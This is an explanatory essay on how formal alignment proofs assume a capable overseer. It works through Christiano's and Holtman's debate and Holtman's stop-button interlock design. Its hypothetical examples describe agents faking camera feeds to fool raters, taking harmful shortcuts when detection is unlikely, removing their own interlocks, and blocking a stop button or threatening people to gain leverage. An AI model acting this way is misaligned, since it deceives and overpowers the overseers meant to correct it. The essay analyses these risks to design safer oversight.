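# Assuming a Capable Overseer in Formal Models of AI Alignment

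## What does it mean to assume an overseer in the agent's environment?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want them to do. Part of the field uses formal models, in which researchers describe an AI system and its surroundings mathematically, state some assumptions, and prove that the system will behave acceptably. Many of these proofs rely on an overseer, which can be a person, an institution or another machine. The overseer may answer the system's questions, mark its work, or have the power to switch it off or impose fines. An overseer assumption is the premise that such an overseer exists and is capable enough for its job.

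In a 2021 comment on *My research methodology*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman wrote that machine learning researchers habitually assume nothing about an agent's environment. They therefore cannot assume, he wrote, that it contains a "powerful oversight body" that helps to keep the agent aligned. He thought the field was far too reluctant to make such assumptions. The meaning of this assumption depends on the words "agent" and "environment", which have exact meanings here.

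### Agent, environment, reward and policy

The usual definitions of agent and environment come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, calls the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, s, and picks an action, a. The environment responds with a new state, s′, and a numerical reward, r. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. It chooses actions using a policy, which is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions.

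One function describes the environment completely:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, if the agent takes action a in state s. Weather, machinery and other people enter the model only through these probabilities. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. If it keeps searching on a low battery, the battery lasts with probability β. Otherwise the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it, which gives a reward of −3. The rescuer appears in the table of probabilities only as a row in which searching on "low" leads to "high" with probability 1 − β, so the model assumes that the rescuer always comes. This makes a person's reliability a fact about the environment, and overseer assumptions do the same in safety arguments.

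Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, even if the agent knows exactly how that thing works. By this rule, a robot's motors, the computation of its reward, and an overseer all belong to the environment. But the rule doesn't address the possibility that an agent unable to change its overseer arbitrarily may still be able to mislead it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) questions the clean separation between agent and environment. In the standard models, the agent is like someone playing a video game, who interacts with the game's world only through the controller. A real agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and has no such well-defined channels. The paper also describes the standard loop in a more general form, in which each observation and reward can depend on the whole history of the interaction. This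 form suits overseers because they remember past interactions. A supervisor who caught the agent cheating on Monday will watch it more closely on Tuesday, so p must include that memory.

### Where the overseer enters the mathematics

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds an overseer to an ordinary environment, whose transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state. A finished agent proposes an action at every step, then chooses either to "play", which means acting on its proposal, or to "ask". At the same time, a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, an operator called Over takes the state and the proposed action and returns the same action, a different one, or "off", which puts the system in a state it never leaves. In every other case the proposal goes ahead. These rules define a new transition function, P, which includes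 the overseer. The agent still faces states, actions and probabilities, but the same proposal can now lead to a different state than it would under T.

How an agent responds to an overseer's intervention depends on how it learns. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed common learning algorithms in settings where a supervisor's intervention makes the executed action differ from the chosen one. Some algorithms ignore the interventions completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce their reward. A guarantee therefore usually needs assumptions about both the agent and the overseer.

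Assuming an overseer restricts the set of environments that a proof has to cover. Without any restriction, little can be proved. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which until it is too late to switch. Suppose it picks action 1 with probability w. It then ends up in hell with probability 1 − w if action 1 leads to heaven, and with probability w if action 1 leads to hell. The larger of these probabilities is at least one half, so every agent has at least a 50% chance of ending up in hell in one of the two possible worlds.

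The agent may also have a mentor it can consult. In the general setup of Plaut and colleagues, a single function takes the history so far and returns both the next state and the correct action, which one can read as the mentor's answer. If the answers are good, the agent can tell the two worlds apart by asking one question. But the function's definition also allows it to pair each world with advice to take the wrong action. If the set of possible environments includes those pairings, the agent is no better off than it was without a mentor. Assuming a competent mentor means excluding those pairings from the set.

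### What overseers do, and five properties a model must fix

Overseers in formal models play four roles, and each affects a different part of p. An adviser answers questions, and the answers reach the agent as information in the next state. A judge scores the agent's outputs, and the score becomes the reward. An operator changes which action takes effect by stopping or correcting the agent. An enforcer punishes the agent by lowering its reward after the fact.

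Actual oversight mixes these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the process into monitoring and intervention and places it within layers from staff and managers to regulators and government. The "overseer" in a formal model may have to represent all of these.

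Whatever the job, the model has to settle five things about whoever does it.

The first assumption is about what the overseer sees. In the Oversight Game, the human can affect an action only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be too burdensome or infeasible, and they acknowledge that safety then depends on the agent's willingness to defer.

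Formal models also make assumptions about how well the overseer judges. One of their experiments, on a grid with patches of lava, requires very little of the human, who knows nothing of the agent's task and picks at random among moves that avoid the lava. Even so, the human has to recognise lava every time. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes poor choices, but they measure the agent's performance against the mentor's, so the guarantee is weaker when the mentor is mediocre.

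The overseer must also be able to act in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, observes that if an agent takes an irreversible step and asks afterwards, the human has been notified of the step but had no control over it. This cannot happen in the Oversight Game, because the operator always acts before the agent's action takes effect.

A competent overseer may not act in good faith. Even one who sees a harm, understands it and could stop it may still allow it out of laziness or for profit. Plaut and colleagues define the mentor as showing the agent what the mentor would really do in the agent's place, so their model excludes dishonest advice.

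Last, the model must specify whether the agent can influence the overseer, which it may do without intending to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that the work of overseeing AI agents itself degrades the people who do it. A model with a fixed overseer leaves out this effect.

Research on human oversight outside formal AI theory has arrived at a similar list. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs four things to be effective: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Seeing and judging correspond to the knowledge condition, and good faith to the intentions condition. Acting in time requires both causal power, which an overseer with a broken stop button lacks, and self-control,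 which suffers when the work is dull, as in their example of a person whose mind wanders while watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles. They do not list freedom from the agent's influence as a separate condition, but such influence could undermine any of the four.

### If A, then G

An argument with an overseer assumption has the form "if A, then G", where A is the assumption and G the guarantee. A small example makes both concrete. An agent can do a job honestly, for a reward of 6, or take a harmful shortcut that pays 10. An overseer catches the shortcut with probability q and cancels it, which undoes the harm and leaves the agent with nothing. The shortcut is then worth 10 × (1 − q) on average. Honest work pays best when

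6 > 10 × (1 − q), that is, when q > 0.4.

So A is "the overseer catches and cancels shortcuts with a probability above 0.4", and G is "an agent that maximises its expected reward works honestly". The guarantee is stronger than the assumption that buys it. At q = 0.45 the overseer would miss more than half of all shortcuts, yet the agent never takes one. An assumption that the overseer prevents every harm would also deliver safety, but only by assuming it. (A penalty on top of cancellation would lower the threshold.)

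The example assumes all five properties, and it changes when any of them fails. Suppose the overseer sees 80% of shortcuts, recognises 90% of those as harmful, and stops half of the recognised ones in time. Then q is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the shortcut yields 6.4 on average, more than the 6 from honest work. Poor judgement can also make honest work less rewarding. If the overseer wrongly cancels it with probability f, its average yield falls to 6 × (1 − f), and the threshold for q rises to 0.4 + 0.6f. If f is 0.2, q must exceed 0.52. An overseer acting in bad faith may set q to zero when oversight matters. And if the agent can influence the overseer, q is no longer a fixed number to compare with a threshold.

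The agent's choice also depends on its estimate of q. If the true q is 0.45 but the agent estimates it at 0.3, it expects the shortcut to yield 7 and takes it, and the harm occurs 55% of the time.

None of this makes the original proof wrong. "If A, then G" remains true when A is false, but it then gives no assurance of G. How reassuring the proof is depends on whether anyone can make A true. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions of their theorems as specifications that the designer of the oversight interface is supposed to meet by setting costs and penalties. That is a sensible way to read an assumption about costs, but an assumption about someone's judgement or good faith is harder to make true by design.

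### How the premise can dominate the risk

Because the guarantee depends on A, the total risk has two parts. Write X for the harm:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this formula for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, with A standing for "the argument is sound". The formula also applies when A is an overseer assumption. Suppose that A holds with probability 0.9, that harm is 1% likely if A holds, and that harm is certain if it does not. The total probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.109, or 10.9%. The chance that the overseer assumption is false accounts for 10 of those 10.9 percentage points. A better proof that cut the risk under A to 0.1% would lower the total only to about 10.1%, while raising the probability of A to 0.99 instead would lower it to about 2%.

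Counting harm as certain whenever A fails is pessimistic. If harm followed only a fifth of the time, the total would be 2.9%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) justify the pessimistic version for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an expert has doubt x about the claim that a system's probability of failure is below y. If the expert can say nothing more, the worst-case probability of failure consistent with that belief is x + y − xy. With x = 0.1 and y = 0.01, this is again 10.9%. The bound can never fall below x, however small y is.

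Trials without a failure can lower the bound on the probability of failure quickly. In one example, an expert is 90% sure that this probability is below 0.0005. The bound starts at about 10%, then drops to 0.42% after ten trials without a failure and to 0.13% after fifty. The calculation requires that the trials resemble real use and that any failure would have been detected with certainty. Both conditions are hard to meet for an AI overseer. The first fails if the agent can tell a trial from real use, and the second requires someone who reliably spots what the overseer missed.

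A probability of 0.9 for A may also be harder to reach than it sounds, because A combines several claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-component fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. An overseer assumption has at least five parts, one for each property. If each is 98% likely to hold, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 10%, the figure used in the calculation above. If the properties tend to fail together, the chance that all five hold is higher, up to 98%.

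A second overseer can help for the same reason that Ord and colleagues give for seeking a second, independent argument. Suppose either overseer is enough on its own, and the assumption about each fails independently one time in ten. Both then fail one time in a hundred, and the total risk falls from 10.9% to 2%. If the two always fail together, for example because the same deception works on both, the risk stays at 10.9%.

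## Why add an assumption about the world instead of planning for the worst case?

A designer can try to make an agent safe in every plausible world, or can assume something about the world, such as the presence of a good overseer, and make the agent safe wherever that assumption is true. Christiano aims for the first approach and turns to the second when he gets stuck. Holtman thinks researchers should turn to the second much sooner.

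### Christiano's method

Christiano wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what larger neural networks will learn. In *My research methodology*, he looks for a training algorithm that works however those facts turn out.

He tests each candidate algorithm by trying to tell a failure story, a plausible, detailed account of how the algorithm leads to disaster. If he finds one, he revises or replaces the algorithm and tries again. He also rejects an algorithm if the resulting AI can't compete with less safe AIs. Worst-case analysis means accepting an algorithm only when no plausible failure story remains.

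Christiano's first candidate algorithm is an agent that learns to predict what its cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the agent carries out the plan whose video they would like best. In the failure story, the agent's model of the world is better than the raters'. Some plans take control of the cameras in ways no rater would notice, and the faked pictures look better than anything the agent could really achieve, so it chooses such a plan. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

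Next he gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would miss. But the agent's model might contain facts that no assistant can extract, such as what code is running on a computer out of the cameras' view. A third algorithm searches only for models that people can understand. Christiano first tried to break it with a story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, but he then noticed that no computer can run such a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. The story still worked with a less detailed simulation, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

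One commenter put the method in logical form. The aim is to find an algorithm x that is safe in every plausible world y:

∃x ∀y: Safe(x, y)

Nobody can check every world, so the researcher keeps a list of worlds where an earlier x failed. The researcher picks an x that is safe in every world on the list, looks for a new world where it fails, adds that world to the list, and repeats until the search finds none. Programming-language researchers use the same loop to construct and verify software.

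When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano fills in the failure stories in more detail to see whether they contradict anything he knows. If they do, he may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and discard every story that violates it. The aim then covers only the worlds in which the assumption, A, is true:

∃x ∀y ∈ A: Safe(x, y)

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant. One design acts on its own judgement, and fails in a world where it misjudges an irreversible step. Another asks an engineer to approve every irreversible step, and fails in a world where she approves things she doesn't understand. A third never takes an irreversible step, which makes it safe but useless for running the plant. If we assume that the engineer understands everything she approves, we rule out the world where the second design fails, so it passes the worst-case test. The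 assumption doesn't change the design or the plant, so any real gain in safety has to come from the engineer.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's own example of a helpful assumption is about competition between people and AI systems. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy. That strategy would win the humans a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want.

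The idea builds on an argument by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI can do, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves people with 99% of the total. Christiano can then discard scenarios in which people have AI systems that serve them well but still lose out to a more ruthless competitor.

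The symmetry argument works only if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Threats break this condition, because an AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can threaten to destroy it, but people who do care gain little by copying the threat.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about alignment, objected to the word "assumption" in the comments. He thought Christiano was proposing the goal of making the claim true. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for arguments, and that he would welcome a separate name for the goal. Overseer assumptions can cause the same confusion, because "a competent regulator exists" can be a premise in a proof long before anyone has set up the regulator.

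Wei Dai also thought the assumption unjustified as a default, because people may not understand a rival AI's subtle strategy, and an AI that defers to their short-term preferences may then fail to copy it. Christiano answered that these preferences could be as broad as wanting the AI to gain influence while keeping the user in control. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, and suspected him of using the narrow meaning to argue for safety and the broad one to argue for competitiveness. Christiano replied that the narrower preferences belonged to the agents used in training, and that by short-term preferences he meant what users would want on reflection.

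### Holtman's reply

Holtman at first thought Christiano's approach was essentially the same as his own, but became less sure on a second reading. He focused on the step of adding an assumption, which he thought other researchers avoided for several reasons. One reason he gave is that machine learning, in the narrow sense, means approximating an unknown function from examples, and researchers by default assume nothing about that function. For an agent, the main function to approximate is the one that determines how its environment behaves, so the default also rules out assumptions about an overseer.

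The "Heaven or Hell" problem, which no agent can reliably solve without a mentor, supports Holtman's complaint. But he may overstate how common the habit is, because plenty of formal work on alignment makes assumptions about overseers.

Holtman was glad to see Christiano encourage explicit assumptions, but strategy-stealing was not the kind he would have thought of first. He had designed an agent with three interlocks, safety mechanisms that make it easier for overseers to keep control. He believed Christiano was mainly researching how to make the overseers smarter, whereas his own interlocks made the agent less smart in very specific ways.

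Holtman concedes that the interlocks do not eliminate every failure story. In his example, Christiano's camera-watching agent has the job of making paperclips, and some of its possible actions would modify its own computer and remove the interlocks. The agent's model wrongly predicts that these actions will leave the computer untouched and produce more paperclips than any alternative, so the agent takes them. Holtman accepts that this could happen in theory but assumes that the risk is very low. Simulations and real-life experiments with trained models could make that assumption more credible. He calls this driving the risk down to a residual level.

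He ended by asking Christiano whether assuming low risk would be a valid reason to reject a failure story, or whether the method already included that assumption. As of April 2025, Christiano had not replied in the thread.

His other remarks give Holtman's approach mixed support. In *My research methodology*, he wrote that he would be thrilled if a safety scheme depended on clearly defined, measurable quantities, and Holtman's error rate could be one. He also didn't expect a literal proof of safety. But he told another commenter that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, so Holtman would have to show that the risk is low.

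Holtman's assumption also would not rule out Christiano's camera story. It rules out a model that predicts the wrong pictures, but in Christiano's story the model correctly predicts what the cameras will show, and the pictures are fake. To exclude that story, Holtman would need another assumption, perhaps that overseers can inspect the computer without relying on those cameras.

### How low is low enough?

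A small risk per plan can become a large one when an agent compares many plans. Suppose its model has a probability ε of wrongly rating any given disastrous plan above every safe one. If the agent considers N disastrous plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

With ε at one in a million, the chance of at least one error is about 0.1% for a thousand plans and 63% for a million. The agent looks for the highest-rated plan, so it will pick one of the errors if there are any. Testing can't easily confirm such a low ε, because researchers would need about three million random trials without an error to be 95% confident that it is below one in a million. Limiting the number of plans it compares would help, and is one way to make the agent less smart in a specific respect.

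These numbers support Christiano's caution about the agent, but his own discussion of bridges suggests that overseers are different. One commenter noted that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone betting that real bridges will stay up once completed would reliably win money. Christiano saw no reason why a bridge should be able to stand up in the worst case. He compared egregious misalignment to a program for unpacking compressed files that, when given a malicious file, starts recording everything the user types. Properly written code should never do that, whatever the file contains.

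A person at a stop button is more like the bridge. People fall asleep or get sick, and no design can prevent this in every plausible world, so a strict worst-case standard would reject every arrangement that depends on a human overseer. It makes more sense to accept a low residual risk of human lapses and apply the stricter standard to whether the agent will look for ways to exploit them.

Even the strict standard depends on what counts as plausible. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the method but asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to rule out an algorithm. Shah had a template that seemed to work against any algorithm. In it, the designers overlook some circumstance, the agent learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered, and the rule fails when the overlooked one arises. Christiano wanted to know what the rule and the circumstance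 were, and why the result would be deadly. He adds such details until the story contradicts itself or he is convinced that the rest could be filled in. Shah replied that this took a fair amount of discretion and that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions, though he meant this as a comment on his own abilities rather than on the method.

Shah's template applies equally to an overseer, who may also meet a case that nobody foresaw. If the template counts as a plausible story, it rules out every assumption about an overseer. If it is too vague to count, somebody has to decide how much detail a story needs, and a company that wants to release its agent has a reason to demand a lot of detail.

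Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pressed the same point by asking what "plausible" meant. Under a loose standard, the method would come close to demanding that no failure be physically possible, while under a strict one it would cover only typical cases. Christiano didn't think he needed a firm line. His goal was to make the most plausible remaining story of failure less and less plausible, until it was obviously completely implausible. This is close to reducing a residual risk without quantifying it.

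### What security proofs leave out

Christiano cited cryptography as a field that began with a similar method. Early cryptographers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and only gradually turned them into exact definitions of security. Wei Dai asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, and whether he would want "alignment proofs" before letting an AI become superintelligent.

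Christiano thought that a layperson with a background in theory could take almost any practical system with a security proof and describe attacks that the proof does not rule out. He suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to remote computers, as a test case, and guessed that somebody already knew of a material weakness in its proof. This didn't trouble him much, because he believed nobody expects such proofs to cover every attack. He had written proofs himself that ruled out large classes of attack without trying to cover them all. He also doubted the analogy between security and alignment, which seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

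A security proof is still useful if it is clear which attacks it covers, because engineers then know where else to look. Given a proof about an overseer who reads all of an agent's messages, they should look for channels the overseer can't read. But somebody has to do this work. Christiano attributed the weaknesses of practical systems mostly to priorities, since people normally don't care much about security. AI developers in a hurry could neglect their overseers in the same way.

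### When the assumption contains the problem

A proof can be easy because its assumptions already include the hard part. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, raised this worry about Christiano's second algorithm. He wrote that giving the raters AI assistants might already beg the question, because the assistants would have to be aligned too.

A commenter called Ofer generalized the worry, suggesting that perhaps no AI helper can meet two conditions. It must be capable enough to help build safe AI, or to check whether an AI is safe, without making the scheme uncompetitive. It must also be weak or simple enough that it is unlikely to be egregiously misaligned, or that researchers could discover the misalignment in time without another helper. Ofer compared this with evolution, which may have produced no such creature between the first mammal, which was too limited, and humans, who are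 too complicated. An overseer must meet the same conditions, and one strong enough to control the agent may need its own overseer.

An overseer assumption is circular if nobody can establish it without first solving the problem it was meant to simplify. It is a useful simplification if people can establish it another way and solving the problem still depends partly on the agent's design.

In the earlier example, an agent works honestly if its overseer catches more than 40% of harmful shortcuts. Researchers can plant such shortcuts and count how many the overseer catches, without needing a trustworthy agent. If it catches more than 40%, the agent's incentives lead it to work honestly. This makes the assumption useful, as long as the planted shortcuts resemble real ones.

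The assumption that the overseer prevents every harm is circular. Checking it requires a reliable way to tell harmful plans from harmless ones, which is what the overseer was supposed to provide. The assumption also makes the agent's design irrelevant to preventing harm.

Relying on AI helpers is not always circular. If each helper only has to trust a slightly weaker one, and people can check the weakest without help, the argument works like a proof by induction. Ofer objects that people may have no helper to start from. The strategy-stealing assumption may be false, but it isn't circular, because it concerns competition rather than the task of aligning an AI.

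Kokotajlo described a stricter standard than Christiano's, under which the premises of a safety argument must be concrete, highly likely to be true, and free of value-laden concepts. For example, "the overseer is competent and responsible" would not qualify, while "two engineers review every change within an hour and find 95% of planted faults" comes much closer.

### What happened when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

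Even a clear, non-circular assumption that experts widely believe can turn out to be false. Theoretical computer scientists had relied for decades on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any of the 2^n ways to set n variables to true or false satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero.

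Nobody could prove this, so researchers proved results that began "if ETH is true". For example, if ETH is true, the time needed to find the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest group of people who all know each other, grows exponentially with the size of the network. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę*, Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH.

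The evidence for the hypothesis was mostly that people had failed to refute it. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old note pointing out that such failures are not mathematical evidence. In the same blog's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), his co-blogger Lance Fortnow had defended relying on unproved assumptions. Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest ones, including a stronger version of ETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

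In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time of roughly

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The ratio of the exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent is n when n is 65,536, and is still n/2 when n is 2^256. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

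The theorems that assumed ETH are still correct as "if" statements, but they are no longer a reason to believe their conclusions. Those conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow pointed out. For instance, the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Most experts believed that no algorithm could solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps, but Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992. Gasarch wrote that between 15 and 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM in this respect, so the belief that they also needed about n² steps is now known to be false.

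If the overseer turns out to be incompetent, a well-trained agent may keep behaving well, but an agent that worked honestly only because it expected to get caught otherwise will stop. A proof that the agent is safe under a competent overseer doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

Gasarch suggested replacing the failed hypotheses with weaker ones, for example that 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. A weaker assumption usually supports a weaker conclusion. If the overseer in the shortcut example catches only 30% of shortcuts, honest work worth 6 is still guaranteed to be the best choice, but only for jobs where no shortcut is worth more than 6/0.7, or about 8.6.

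An assumption can be worth studying even if it is false. Paturi told AFP, in an interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear. Ryan Williams, an MIT computer scientist who had long disbelieved the stronger version of ETH, said his failed attempts to refute it helped him solve other problems (quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*). Relying on such an assumption to run an agent is riskier. Impagliazzo expected the fall of ETH to have no immediate consequences for almost everyone, but an overseer who fails while a dangerous agent is running may not notice until the harm is done.

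The episode is also a reason to be cautious about Christiano's standard of success, which is that people search for a failure story for some years without finding one. People had tried for 27 years to find a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT before AI systems found one. AI could help search for failure stories too, and people could check any story it found without trusting it. But if it reported finding none, they would have to decide whether to believe it.

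## What must the people at the stop button be able to do?

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives the full design of the agent Holtman mentioned to Christiano, including three interlocks that stop it under set conditions. An emergency stop button works only if the agent doesn't interfere with it and somebody presses it in time. The design mostly deals with the first condition, and much of the second depends on the overseers.

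### The learning world and the planning world

The learning world is the world the agent acts in, which for a deployed agent is the real one. The agent records the states it has seen, the actions it took and what followed. Its learning system uses this record to produce a function L, which approximates how the environment behaves.

The planning world is a simulation inside the agent's computer. It starts from the current state, s, uses L to predict the results of actions, and scores them with a reward function R. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward in this simulation,

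U_p = E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It then carries out the first action of that policy in the learning world, observes the result, and builds a new planning world for the next step.

Designers normally want the planning world to be as accurate as possible, but Holtman makes it wrong in one specific respect. The real agent has an operating mode, which starts at "go". In that mode it takes the action that its planning world recommends. In "stop" mode it does nothing, and it never leaves that mode. The mode changes to "stop" if

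stop_pressed(s) or t > T_max or U_p > U_max

The first condition is the stop button. The second is a time limit, which stops the agent after T_max steps in case its overseers have become unable to act. The third is a power limit, which stops the agent once it expects to achieve its goals too well, because an agent that suddenly became much more capable might act too fast for anyone to reach the button. Holtman treats U_p as a measure of power from any source, including intelligence and money. The time and power limits work automatically, but somebody still has to choose sensible values for T_max and U_max.

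The planning world has none of the three interlocks. The button exists there as an object, and the agent can predict that people will press it, but pressing it there doesn't stop the agent.

Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips per step, γ is 0.9, and the agent expects somebody to press the button after five steps. Blocking the button takes one step, in which the agent makes no paperclips. An agent with an accurate planning world expects a discounted total of about 41 paperclips from leaving the button alone and 90 from blocking it, so it blocks the button. Without interlocks in the planning world, the totals are 100 and 90, so the agent leaves the button alone.

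In Holtman's terms, this agent has no direct incentive to control the button, because the button's effect on the agent makes no difference to its plans. A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the interlocks keep it from getting more reward, and would remove them. Holtman replies that this confuses two agents. Only the simulated agent maximises R, and it has no interlocks to remove. The real agent just copies the simulated agent's actions until an interlock triggers. More intelligence would make the agent better at finding plans in the planning world, but it wouldn't by itself add interlocks to that world.

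*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the AI's primary goal, a more unorthodox way to deal with resistance to being turned off. Such an AI has no reason to resist shutdown, but it may have a reason to behave badly until somebody presses the button. Holtman's agent, by contrast, is supposed to have no preference about whether it is shut down.

### Can programmers find the off switch in a learned model?

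Holtman also presented the design from *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that programmers could block an agent's reasoning about being turned off if they knew where that idea was in its world model. But he expected the agent to learn its model from scratch and keep changing it. If programmers deleted the idea, the agent might reinvent it, or it might have four unconnected ways of thinking about the same thing, and they would have to find them all.

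Holtman answered that programmers don't need to find anything inside the learned part, because they write the overall structure of the planning world by hand, including the rule that the simulated agent can always take another action. The learning system supplies only L, which predicts how the environment responds to each action. L may accurately model the button and the people who press it, since the hand-written structure ensures that pressing the button doesn't stop the simulated agent.

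Byrnes then asked how this differed from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman thought that a reasonably curious agent would eventually find out about a secret switch, and safety would then depend on whether the agent cared about it. Holtman's agent can know all about the button, but it has no direct incentive to care about it if L is perfectly accurate. It would gain such an incentive only by making a large and specific mistake, such as believing that the button sets off explosives in its paperclip factory.

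L could also mistakenly include a copy of the agent's own stopping mechanism. For example, L might predict that half the time, the outcome depends on what the real, stoppable agent would do, rather than on the action being considered. Pressing the button would then reduce the simulated agent's reward, giving that agent a reason to resist. Holtman considers this mistake very unlikely with a good learning system, because L is supposed to describe how the environment responds to any action, and the agent's records contain evidence of those responses.

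This is a good answer for an agent with a separate planner whose structure programmers can write. It doesn't help much with a large neural network, where any planning happens inside the learned weights, so Byrnes's question remains open for such systems.

### The race to the button

Even with a perfect L, the agent may have what Holtman calls indirect incentives to control the button, which come from the button's effect on other people. In his example, an agent that makes paperclips considers threatening to kill everyone in the planning world unless they help it make more. If L models people well, it predicts that they are more likely to give in when they can't reach the stop button. The button wouldn't stop the simulated agent, but the simulated people don't know that. So the best plan may be to block the button and then make the threats.

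The overseer assumption is that oversight "always wins every race to the stop button" in the planning world. According to Holtman, the agent then loses any incentive to control the button. But if the agent finds a plan with a good chance of winning the race, that plan may become its best one. With luck, the plan is so promising that U_p rises above U_max, and the power limit stops the agent before it takes the first step. Otherwise, U_p stays below the limit and the agent has become unsafe.

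The size of the gap between these cases depends on the stakes. Suppose ordinary production is worth 100 to the agent, successful coercion is worth 1,000, and a failed attempt leaves it with 80. If it expects to win the race with probability p, an attempt is worth

1,000p + 80(1 − p) = 80 + 920p

This exceeds 100 when p is above about 2.2%. With U_max at 500, the power limit triggers only when p is above about 46%. Between those two figures, the agent tries to seize the button and the interlock does nothing. Lowering U_max to 110 narrows that range to 2.2% to 3.3%, but the agent would then also stop whenever it found an honest way to make 10% more paperclips.

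If coercion were worth 100,000, an attempt would be worthwhile at any p above 0.02%, so the overseers would have to look almost unbeatable to deter the agent. But the power limit of 500 would now trigger when p reached 0.42%. The interlock is therefore better at stopping plans with an enormous payoff than plans that would make the agent moderately more powerful.

All of these probabilities come from the agent's model of its overseers. If the agent underestimates them, it may try to block the button and be stopped first, since the button works until the agent blocks it. An agent that overestimates them may behave well even though nobody could have stopped it. The assumption therefore requires overseers to look capable enough to deter an attempt and, if one happens anyway, to notice it and press the button before the agent blocks it. Holtman advises the people and automated systems that oversee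 the agent to watch for attempts to block access to the button.

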